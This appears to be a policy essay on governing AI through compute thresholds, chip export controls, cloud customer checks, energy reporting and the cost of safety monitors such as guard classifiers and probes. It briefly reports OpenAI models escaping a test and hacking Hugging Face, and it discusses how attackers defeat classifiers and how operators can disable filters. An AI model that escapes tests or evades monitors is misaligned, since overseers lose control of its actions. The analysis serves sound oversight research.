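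Compute is a convenient filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. SB 53 directs California's reviewers to prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before they train or deploy a model, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well. Estimating it from the number of chips and the length of the run takes almost no work, whereas a thorough test for dangerous capabilities needs specialists and takes weeks.

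When a compute threshold serves as a filter, missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one, because a closer look will clear the harmless model but nobody will examine the one that was missed. Hooker's objection is therefore more serious for a high threshold such as California's than for the EU's. For the same reason, the EU's power to designate smaller models is valuable, provided that officials learn about those models in time.

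### Lower numbers, capability tests and duties on companies

A lower threshold would catch more of the efficient models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks put leading models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure suggests this overstates the gap, since most of this year's Claude models are at most ten times the threshold. But Sacks is right that more companies would be affected over time. On the assumptions used above, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million today and would cost under $2 million in five years.

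A revenue test can spare most start-ups the heaviest duties. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million while drafting the bill. But a well-funded laboratory with little revenue would also escape those duties, and so would a small company that releases a dangerous open-weight model.

Capability triggers apply when a model demonstrates a specific ability, such as breaking into a company's network unaided. Because they depend on the dangerous ability itself, better algorithms do not make them obsolete. But nobody can test a model until it has been trained, and by then thieves may be able to steal the weights. Testers can also miss abilities if they use the wrong prompts or give the model too few attempts. A law that relied on tests alone would have to make every developer run them or find a simpler way to decide which developers must, and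 training compute is the obvious candidate.

Pretraining loss, the prediction error left after a model's initial training, might serve as something in between. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He proposed this as a voluntary measure rather than a legal test. Better algorithms achieve a lower loss with the same amount of computing, so a limit on loss would account for progress that a compute threshold misses. Kaplan shared Anthropic's figures in reply but warned that the measure does not capture reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss would give developers a reason to shift effort to that later stage.

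Governments can also place duties on companies regardless of how any one model was trained. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative filed with the California Attorney General, lists tests such as a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research, or over 500 employees working on AI. Training a system with more than 10^26 operations is only one of the tests, and the company must also have systems with frontier capabilities. Anthropic could not avoid such a law by training its next model more efficiently.

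Duties on companies also suit risks that arise before a model is released. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to toughen it after OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. In November 2026, California's government went further and recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Legislators would still have to decide how much of this a three-person start-up should do.

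| Trigger | When a developer knows it applies | Effect of better algorithms | Who can escape it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before training | More capable models fall below it | Developers of efficient, distilled or fine-tuned models |
| Pretraining loss | During training | Models reach it with less compute | Developers who rely on reinforcement learning |
| Capability test | After training | Models reach it with less compute | Developers whom nobody tests, or whose tests miss something |
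| Company size | Before training | None | Small companies and independent developers |

Legislators can combine these triggers, as existing laws already do to some extent. The EU pairs a compute threshold with the power to designate individual models, and California pairs one with a revenue test. California's combination is weaker for efficient models, because a developer's revenue matters only once it crosses 10^26. If SB 53 also applied its full duties to models below the threshold whenever their developer earned more than $500 million, it would cover all of this year's Claude models without affecting small companies. It would still miss a capable model from a small developer, and if that developer published the weights, the model could be on thousands of private machines before a regulator had tested it.

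## Can governments still see or limit AI through chips and electricity?

Once a model's weights are public, governments can no longer control it through its developer, but anyone who runs it still needs chips and electricity. A single gaming card can now run a capable model, so tracking chips and electricity helps only if having more computing power still lets someone do more.

### Why quantity still matters

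*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a reason to expect that quantity will matter more. Extra inference can partly replace extra training. Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference can help as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pretraining computation, though the gains often level off after a few such increases. If most future progress comes from extra inference, and the best results take 100 times as much inference per task, a company's chips could do only 1% as many tasks as with an equally capable model that needed no extra inference.

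Stolen or downloaded weights would also be worth less. Suppose a developer's training costs come to $1 per task and running the model costs another $1. Someone who gets the weights for free saves half the total. If running the model costs $100 per task, they save only about 1%, and they still need the chips.

Ord also describes two ways the same trend would make control harder. First, someone who needs only a few good answers, for instance about how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, can afford to spend 100 times as much on each, and the extra inference would make more models capable of providing them. Second, companies can spread inference over many sites more easily than training, so more companies could supply it, and customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls would become less effective.

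The argument depends on where developers use the extra inference. They can use it during training, by teaching a new model to quickly give the answers that an earlier model reasoned through at length. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. The final version had an estimated rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 when it didn't. The best human players are in the low 3,000s. Skill gained this way is in the weights, so anyone who copies them gets it without repeating the search that produced it.

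Since Ord wrote, agents have come to use far more tokens per task than chatbots did, and the models that fit on one gaming card have kept improving. How much AI someone can run therefore matters a great deal for some uses and hardly at all for others. One private machine is enough to write a convincing fraudulent email, but an attack on thousands of companies at once may need thousands of agents.

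Running even one copy of the largest models takes a lot of hardware. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* what it would take to run an open-weight model of that class. He guessed a size of about eight trillion parameters, partly from Anthropic's prices, and put the hardware at around 100 H100s, costing roughly $10,000 a day. He warned readers not to treat these figures as ground truth and said the model might run very slowly on that hardware. The 100 H100s would have enough memory. At eight bits per weight, the model would fill all 8,000 GB, and at four bits it would leave half of that free for stored context.

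Lambert concludes that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it. Hobbyists could not afford $10,000 a day, but a well-funded criminal group could afford a week. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the cost would be about half as much. Most users would probably instead pay a hosting company, which could log their requests.

### How many copies each machine can run

Suppose a laptop has 24 GB of memory free for a model, a server has eight H100s with 640 GB of memory in total, and a data centre has 10,000 such servers and draws about 100 megawatts. Each runs as many agents as its memory allows, and the agents share the weights.

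- The small model is the 15 GB one from earlier examples. Each agent needs another 4 GB for its stored context, which is about what Mistral-7B needs for 32,000 tokens.
- The large model is Lambert's, with 4,000 GB of weights at four bits and an assumed 20 GB of context per agent. The data centre keeps one set of its weights on every 100 chips.

Now suppose developers find a way to do the same work with a tenth of the memory, for both weights and context.

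| Agents running at once | Laptop | Server | Data centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model, now | 2 | 156 | 1.6 million |
| Small model, after the tenfold gain | 56 | 1,596 | 16 million |
| Large model, now | 0 | 0 | 160,000 |
| Large model, after the tenfold gain | 0 | 120 | 3 million |

With the small model, the number of agents the laptop can run grows 28-fold, the largest proportional gain, because the weights previously filled most of its memory. The data centre still runs about 285,000 times as many agents as the laptop. If good results also came to need 100 times as much inference, as in Ord's scenario, the laptop's 56 agents together would complete about half as many tasks as one agent does now.

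The server's result with the large model may matter most for oversight. Before the efficiency gain, running that model takes more than 50 H100s. Afterwards, anyone with $300,000 can buy a server that runs 120 agents using the model. A government that restricts large clusters would still have influence over the data centre, but no longer over the server.

### What American export controls cover

The American export controls on AI chips score each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Since October 2023, a score of 4,800 has been enough to bring a chip under the controls.

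This score measures arithmetic, but how fast a chip generates answers depends mainly on how fast it reads its memory. Nvidia took advantage of this difference when it designed the H20 for the Chinese market. The H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100 but reads its memory slightly faster, which suits it to inference. The US government extended its licence requirement to the H20 in April 2025.

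Export controls exempt most gaming cards, but not the fastest. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,700 on the controls' performance measure when it calculates with 4-bit numbers, which is over the limit, so Nvidia made a slower version for China. People in most other countries can buy the full-speed card in a shop, and the controls don't affect cards that people already own.

The newest controls cover rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters must also investigate who owns their customers. The bureau, part of the Commerce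 Department, wrote that it wanted to control computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so the rule explicitly covers inference. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

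Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a combined score above 12 million, and that linked data centres count as one. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Sites that already supply more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the limit may change. The rule also formally removes an export control on model weights that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 and the government never enforced.

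The limit restricts training much more than inference. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take just over a year to do 10^25 operations, the EU's compute threshold. But they have 60,800 GB of memory, enough to hold about 20 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 4-bit weights and leave half the memory for stored context. A Chinese company could serve many customers from such a site without a licence. Because the limit is a fixed score, more efficient models will let the company serve more customers each year.

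How many chips reach China also depends on Nvidia and the Chinese government. The US government had approved sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but in July an American commerce official said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped all AI chip sales to China by mid-November.

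Renting has become harder too. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia has set its cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers, and that the weaker cards that companies may legally sell to China are running short. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips has risen to $2.8 million. A planned restriction that would extend the controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates is on hold until 10 January 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

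These shortages seem to limit Chinese companies' services more than their models. Moonshot lacked the capacity to serve new subscribers in July, but people in other countries can run its Kimi K3.1 Pro weights on American chips. The controls therefore reduce how much AI a Chinese company can sell or use, which matters for the bureau's national security purposes. They do much less to stop a criminal in a third country from getting a capable model.

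### How Chinese chips compare

Export controls are less effective if Chinese chips can do the same job. James reports that domestic chips already lead the Chinese market. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper by Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists specifications and assumed prices for the H100 and two of Huawei's Ascend chips.

| | Nvidia H100 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
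| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit operations a second | 990 trillion | 320 trillion | 600 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB | 64 GB | 128 GB |
| Assumed price | $25,000 | $16,000 | $26,000 |

For the same money, the 910C offers about 40% less arithmetic than the H100 but about 50% more memory, so it is better for running large models than its score under the export rules suggests. However, the H100 dates from 2022, and Nvidia's newer chips are well ahead of both.

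Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of the 910C chips. It has 49,152 GB of memory, compared with 13,824 GB in a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, and does about 40% more arithmetic. But SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CloudMatrix draws almost four times as much power as the Nvidia rack, and about 2.3 times as much per operation. Per gigabyte of memory, it draws only about 1.1 times as much.

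These figures suggest that the gap is smaller for inference than for training, but they don't measure energy per answer, which also depends on software and on how full the batches are. China can also partly make up for inefficient chips by building more power stations, so a shortage of chips probably restricts its AI companies more than the chips' electricity use does.

### Checks on cloud customers

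Governments can require companies that rent out chips to know their customers, as banks must, instead of controlling who buys the chips. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which a cloud company would verify who owns and runs a customer's business and what the customer wants the chips for. The company would add up the chip-hours each customer uses and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal compute threshold. It would not look at the customer's data or code.

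This works much better for training than for inference. On H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. If the first warning comes at a quarter of that, it comes at 1.75 million chip-hours.

| Use | Chip-hours | Warning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training run of 10^25 operations | 7 million | Yes |
| Lambert's eight-trillion-parameter model on 100 H100s for a year | 876,000 | No |
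| Smaller open model on one eight-chip server for a month | 5,800 | No |

The identity check would still apply to all three customers if the law required it for every rental. It would be most useful against sanctioned companies and people another provider had already banned. A customer can split the work between several cloud companies, so those companies would have to share information, and most have commercial reasons not to. The November rule requires this sort of check, but only to find customers with owners in China and the other listed countries.

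Cloud companies could also try to infer what their customers are doing from outside signals such as power draw and network traffic. Ansari cites software that identified AI training this way with 95% accuracy. Because large training runs are rare, most of its alarms could still be false. If one job in 100 were a training run and the software were right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, then out of 10,000 jobs it would flag 95 of the 100 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five alarms in six would be false. Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

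### Checks built into the chip

A check inside the chip could in principle work wherever the chip is, including in a private building. Ansari rated 20 hardware-level measures by how close they are to practical use. Ansari rated those that rely on existing company records the closest, and counting operations on the chip among the furthest.

| Measure | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
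| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | They leave out privately owned machines |
| Software that recognises training | Usable now with cooperative customers | Customers might disguise their work |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can use several companies |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype exists |

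Engineers have proposed three ways to count operations. The cheapest is to use counters that chips such as the H100 already contain. But chipmakers designed these counters for finding faults, and owners can reach them through the chip's control software, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against an owner who is determined to cheat. Another design puts a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the main chip. This design is easier to protect, but it fails entirely if someone breaks the guard processor, and it might slow the main chip down.

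The remaining design scatters up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block has a computing allowance that shrinks with use, and it switches off essential circuits when the allowance runs out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but the blocks are exposed across the chip.

Ansari argues that governments should not wait for tamper-proof chips. It may be enough for tampering to leave traces that an inspector can find, as with the seals that international inspectors use on nuclear material. Even so, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Work that began in April 2026 would therefore take effect between late 2031 and 2034. If the computation needed for a fixed test score kept falling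 threefold a year, it would fall about 400-fold by the earlier date. An operation count that looks suspicious today would then be ordinary.

Location checks are simpler. The chip answers a coded message from a server at a known place, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This could identify smuggled chips without revealing anything about the owner's work.

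None of these measures would help much with private machines. Manufacturers cannot add most of them to chips already sold, and the proposals concern data-centre accelerators. Extending them to gaming cards would mean monitoring millions of people who have nothing to do with AI.

### Training spread over small sites

Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, published in May 2026, simulates training runs that a developer deliberately spreads over many small sites with ordinary internet connections. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the registration limit in the strictest proposal he found. Newer training methods make such runs possible because they require the sites to exchange far less data than chips in a data centre do.

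In the simulation, a developer could pass the EU's compute threshold with about $31 million of hardware and California's with about $3.8 billion. The resulting model would be worse than one trained with as many operations in a single data centre, because small sites lack the memory for a large model and combining their work is inefficient. The simulated run of 10^26 operations produces a model about as good as a well-designed run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations in a single data centre.

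The lower figure is better supported than the higher one. The largest real run Rahman found that used these methods took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. He based the efficiency estimates on experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model training in parallel, but some of the simulated runs use up to 250 times as many. Spreading a run out also costs about three times as much as keeping it in one place, so a developer who isn't trying to avoid oversight has little reason to do it. But as algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models at the cheaper end of this range.

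Rahman finds that limiting or watching internet traffic would do little good, since a small site needs no more bandwidth than a household. He recommends these measures instead:

- a register of chips, with checks on their location;
- rewards for whistleblowers, because hundreds of sites need many staff and any of them might talk;
- inspections at short notice, like those that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites;
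- a registration limit based on memory as well as speed.

The memory limit would be 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that it would raise the cost of secretly passing the EU's threshold by about 50%. It would also suit inference better than a limit on speed, because memory determines which models a site can run. A site that held Kimi K3.1 Pro's 1,400 GB of weights in such memory would have to register. Kimi K2.6, at 500 GB, would fit on an unregistered server, and gaming cards would not count because they use a different kind of memory. A tenfold cut in size would put even Lambert's eight-trillion-parameter model below the limit.

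### What electricity reveals

An AI chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, so a large data centre needs grid connections, building permits and cooling equipment that outsiders can see in public records and satellite images. Sastry and colleagues give a figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, excluding cooling. The per-chip figure gives a rough idea of how visible smaller sites are.

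| Site | Power | How visible it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer with one RTX 5090 | Up to 1 kW | Uses less power than many kettles |
| 16 H100s | 20 kW | Uses about as much as 16 average American homes |
| 100 H100s, enough for Lambert's model | 125 kW | Uses less than many fast chargers for electric cars |
| 760 H100s, the new American limit | 950 kW | A utility would notice, but a factory can use as much |
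| 20,000 H100s | 25 MW | Needs a large building with obvious cooling equipment |
| Amazon's site in New Carlisle | 1.1 GW | Easy to follow from permits and satellite images |

Power use shows that a building contains something energy-hungry, but doesn't identify it. Climate simulations and financial modelling can look much like AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training. The paper gives the example of BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022. Training it used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of about 150 kilowatts, which is well within the range of an ordinary commercial building.

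Inspectors can estimate a site's computing from its power use, but they need to know which chips are inside. If leading chips become 40% more efficient each year, a megawatt supports nearly twice as much arithmetic after two years and more than five times as much after five. An estimate that assumes older chips would be far too low.

More efficient models reduce power use further. If models and chips improve at the yearly rates used in the opening section, a service that draws 500 kilowatts to answer a fixed number of questions a day would draw about 28 kilowatts after two years. A leading company would probably use the saving to answer more questions, so its site would stay visible. Someone who only wants to keep a fixed operation going could let its power use fall until it looked like that of any other small business.

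### What energy reporting adds

Energy-reporting rules give officials information they would otherwise have to guess. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres to report each year if their computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Operators send figures such as total energy use, water use and waste heat to a European database, which publishes only combined totals. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The EU AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy use, though many open-weight models below the Act's compute threshold are exempt.

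The directive is meant to save energy, and the reports do not show which models a data centre trains or runs. They could still help officials check a developer's claims. Under the assumptions above, a training run of 10^25 operations on H100s uses about 8.8 gigawatt-hours before cooling. A site that reported using 2 gigawatt-hours for the whole year could not have completed that run on such chips. A figure of 50 gigawatt-hours would be enough for the run, but the electricity could also have been used for other work, such as hosting websites.

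The 500-kilowatt limit corresponds to about 400 H100s, so the 100 chips in Lambert's estimate would fall well below it. The limit may also stop covering some large training runs as chips become more efficient. A site just under the limit can use at most 4.4 gigawatt-hours a year, half of what the run of 10^25 operations needs on H100s. With chips twice as efficient, that site could complete the run in a year without having to report. Lowering the limit to 20 kilowatts would cover a group of 16 H100s, but it would also cover the server rooms of many ordinary companies, and the reports would still not show which of them were running AI.

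## Does cheaper computing also make oversight cheaper?

A site's chips and electricity use show roughly how much computing it does, but not what its users ask for. A provider can find that out by having software read the requests and answers. Cheaper inference lowers the cost of these checks, but people still have to do much of the follow-up when the software flags something.

### What a monitor adds to the bill

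Providers commonly check use with a separate, smaller model, called a classifier or guard. It works like this:

1. The guard reads the user's request and scores how likely it is to be harmful, for example by seeking help with a chemical weapon.
2. If the score is below a limit the provider has set, the main model begins to answer.
3. The guard reads the answer as it appears, and the software cuts it off if the score passes the limit.

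The guard uses little energy per token because it mostly reads. Its cost relative to the main model's is

overhead = (monitor's cost per token × share of traffic checked) ÷ main model's cost per token

Suppose the main model costs $10 per million tokens, the monitor costs $0.20, and the provider checks everything.

| | Main model | Monitor | Overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | $10 | $0.20 | 2% |
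| Only the main model becomes ten times cheaper | $1 | $0.20 | 20% |
| Both become ten times cheaper | $1 | $0.02 | 2% |
| Only the monitor becomes ten times cheaper | $10 | $0.02 | 0.2% |

When only the main model gets cheaper, monitoring costs the provider no more than before but makes up a much larger share of its spending. The provider could bring that share back to 2% by checking a random tenth of the traffic, but it would then miss at least nine in ten harmful requests.

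A more efficient chip makes both the main model and its monitor cheaper to run. Distilling the main model into a smaller one leaves the monitor's cost unchanged unless the monitor can shrink too, which depends on its task. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) found that larger classifiers caught more disguised requests for dangerous information at the same rate of false alarms. Size seems to matter less for ordinary content moderation. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, a guard model with 20 billion parameters did as well as one with 120 billion on two moderation tests.

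### From 24% to about 1%

The best-documented example comes from Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained classifiers on artificial examples that an AI model generated from written rules about what to allow and forbid. In one test, they used versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. The guarded system blocked 95% of attempts to get round its safety training, compared with 14% for Sonnet alone. The classifiers increased the computing needed for inference by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

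Having Haiku read an entire Sonnet exchange cost about 24% as much as the exchange itself. In a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer 607. Anthropic then charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet, so an average exchange cost 6.7 cents. Having Haiku read all of it, at $0.80 per million tokens, cost 1.6 cents. Nearly all of that was for reading users' input.

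*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared that type of system with three newer designs. Paid testers tried to extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and the researchers counted a serious failure when a single attack method worked on more than five of the questions.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the old design | Serious failures per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
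| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (old design) | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, with a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, with a larger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The differences in cost are much clearer than the differences in failure rates, which are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks.

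The last two designs save money by using the larger classifier only on suspicious exchanges. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the formula:

total cost = cost of the cheap check + share passed on × cost of the larger classifier

The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the larger one and passes roughly 10% of traffic on to it, so using both costs about 43% as much as running the larger classifier on everything. A probe costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 5.5%, about an eighth of the cost with the small classifier. These savings come from the design of the monitor, and better chips would add to them.

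Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead of the probe design at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. This is not strictly comparable with the earlier 23.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Opus 4's list price per token was five times as high. But the table compares the monitoring systems directly and shows a similar saving, about 29-fold.

### Why a probe costs so little

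A simple probe multiplies each intermediate number that the main model computes for a token by a weight learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

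The probe can be this simple because the main model has already done the hard work of interpreting the text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate guards that used 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the main model. On prompts about biological weapons, their better probes did at least as well as the 2% guard. The researchers had not yet tested the probes against attackers trying to defeat them.

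Probes also make it less of a problem when the main model's costs fall faster than its monitor's. A probe reuses the main model's computation, so only the larger classifier's costs can fall more slowly, and that classifier processes a small share of traffic. However, only whoever runs the main model can use a probe. A business that buys answers through an online service normally cannot see the intermediate numbers that a probe uses.

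Google has had similar results with requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every request with a model as capable as the main one could double the cost. They combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged only the cases where the probe was unsure. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error rates were highly uncertain. Google has since used these findings to build probes into Gemini. But probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much, so the researchers had to design new kinds of probe.

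### Checks that still use a lot of computing

Other monitors use far more than 1%. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some launches, which equals 19% of the computing used for everything else. OpenAI also uses small classifiers to pick out sensitive material, which a reasoning model then compares with a detailed written policy. Staff can then change the rules by editing the policy instead of training a new classifier. According to the technical report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

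Defences that write a lot of text use a lot of energy and time for the same reason that long answers do. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that energy use and delay rose in proportion to the number of tokens a defence generated. One method that processes each request several times increased both more than fivefold for Llama 3.1 8B, while simple rule-based checks added very little.

Monitoring agents also takes a lot of compute, probably because their sessions are long and a harmful plan may become clear only after many steps. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever the model uses tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says this came "with significant compute cost".

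Specialised chips might lower such costs, because guards are small and run constantly. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, describe a design from their company, Exstill, that holds a small model and its users' conversations entirely on the chip. Unlike the Taalas chip, it can load new weights, so an operator could update the guard when new kinds of misuse appear. They estimate that it would generate each token with 1/690 of the energy used by an Nvidia B300 serving the same 12 users.

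That number is a poor guide to monitoring, because guard models mostly read text rather than generate it. The company estimates that guards would reach a verdict 38 to 39 times faster on its chip than on a B300, in a millisecond or less. All the chip's figures come from simulations, since nobody has manufactured it yet, and the company expects that better software on the B300 would roughly halve the chip's advantage. Still, if the chip reduced a monitor's 2% overhead by only a factor of ten, the overhead would fall to 0.2%.

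### Twenty ways to oversee a running model

Classifiers are one of 20 mechanisms that Ansari assesses in *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026. Six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that the monitoring records are true, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rates their readiness, as with the hardware measures described earlier.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
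| Currently deployable | A major provider already runs the underlying technology | 15 | Token counts, customer identification, output filters, usage limits |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 | Evidence from a sealed part of the hardware that a particular model ran |
| Requires research | Important parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
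| Speculative | Academic idea only | 1 | Energy use per request as a warning sign |

Many of the 15 deployable mechanisms cost little extra, because providers already need them for billing, preventing abuse and sharing out capacity. Mathematical proofs, by contrast, take so much more computing to produce than the answer itself that no provider in the study offers them. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost of both the proof and the answer, so the ratio between them would stay the same unless researchers found more efficient proofs.

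A mechanism rated "deployable" may still fail to stop a determined opponent, so Ansari also rated all 20 mechanisms against opponents with different roles and resources. A "deployer" here is anyone who runs the model, for others or for themselves.

| Opponent | Adequate mechanisms, out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with a state's resources | 3 |
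| Deployer with a state's resources | 0 |

Three mechanisms are partly effective against a state-level deployer: evidence from sealed hardware, signed records of an agent's actions, and usage limits. The other 17 are inadequate. Most of them depend on the operator to keep honest records and leave the filters on, and a government running a model in its own data centre doesn't have to do either.

The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because Ansari assigned all the ratings. A second person checked the readiness of only seven mechanisms, agreeing on five and differing by one step on two. Nobody repeated the ratings of how well the mechanisms work against opponents. The evidence on readiness covers only large commercial services, where oversight is easiest. It comes from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI documents, which Ansari searched for keywords instead of reading in full. The result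 for state-level deployers is more convincing than the individual scores because it follows from who controls the machine.

### What people still have to do

A classifier can refuse a request without human help, but somebody has to read the exchange before the provider bans a customer or calls the police. Suppose the probe design refuses 0.05% of exchanges, and a reviewer earning $40 an hour spends five minutes on each refusal. For 1,000 exchanges at the 6.7 cents calculated earlier, the costs are:

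| | Today | After computing becomes ten times cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main model | $67 | $6.70 |
| Automatic checks, at 1% | $0.67 | $0.07 |
| Human review | $1.67 | $1.67 |
| Checks and review, relative to the main model | 3.5% | 26% |

Human review already costs more than the automatic checks in this example, and cheaper computing makes it by far the largest part of the overhead. The cost of review also rises with use. A service with 100 million exchanges a day would need about 520 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, and about 5,200 if use grew tenfold.

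The reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful and the classifier caught 95% of those, the reviewers would find 950 real cases a day among about 50,000 harmless ones. Providers could save a lot of labour by using a stronger model to sort the cases first, but they would still need people for appeals and for decisions with serious consequences.

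Testing the monitors also takes human time. Sharma and colleagues estimated that outsiders spent about 4,720 hours attacking an early version of their classifiers, and testing Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' final design took another 1,736 hours. Some of this work may become cheaper, since Kramár and colleagues had early success in automating attacks on their own probes.

An investigation also depends on records that the provider may no longer have. Ansari found that OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and let approved customers opt out of having their content stored. Google kept its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models. Police who learn of a crime four months later may find that the logs are gone. If the suspect is abroad, they may need another government's help to get any records, and cheaper chips do not speed up legal steps such as court orders.

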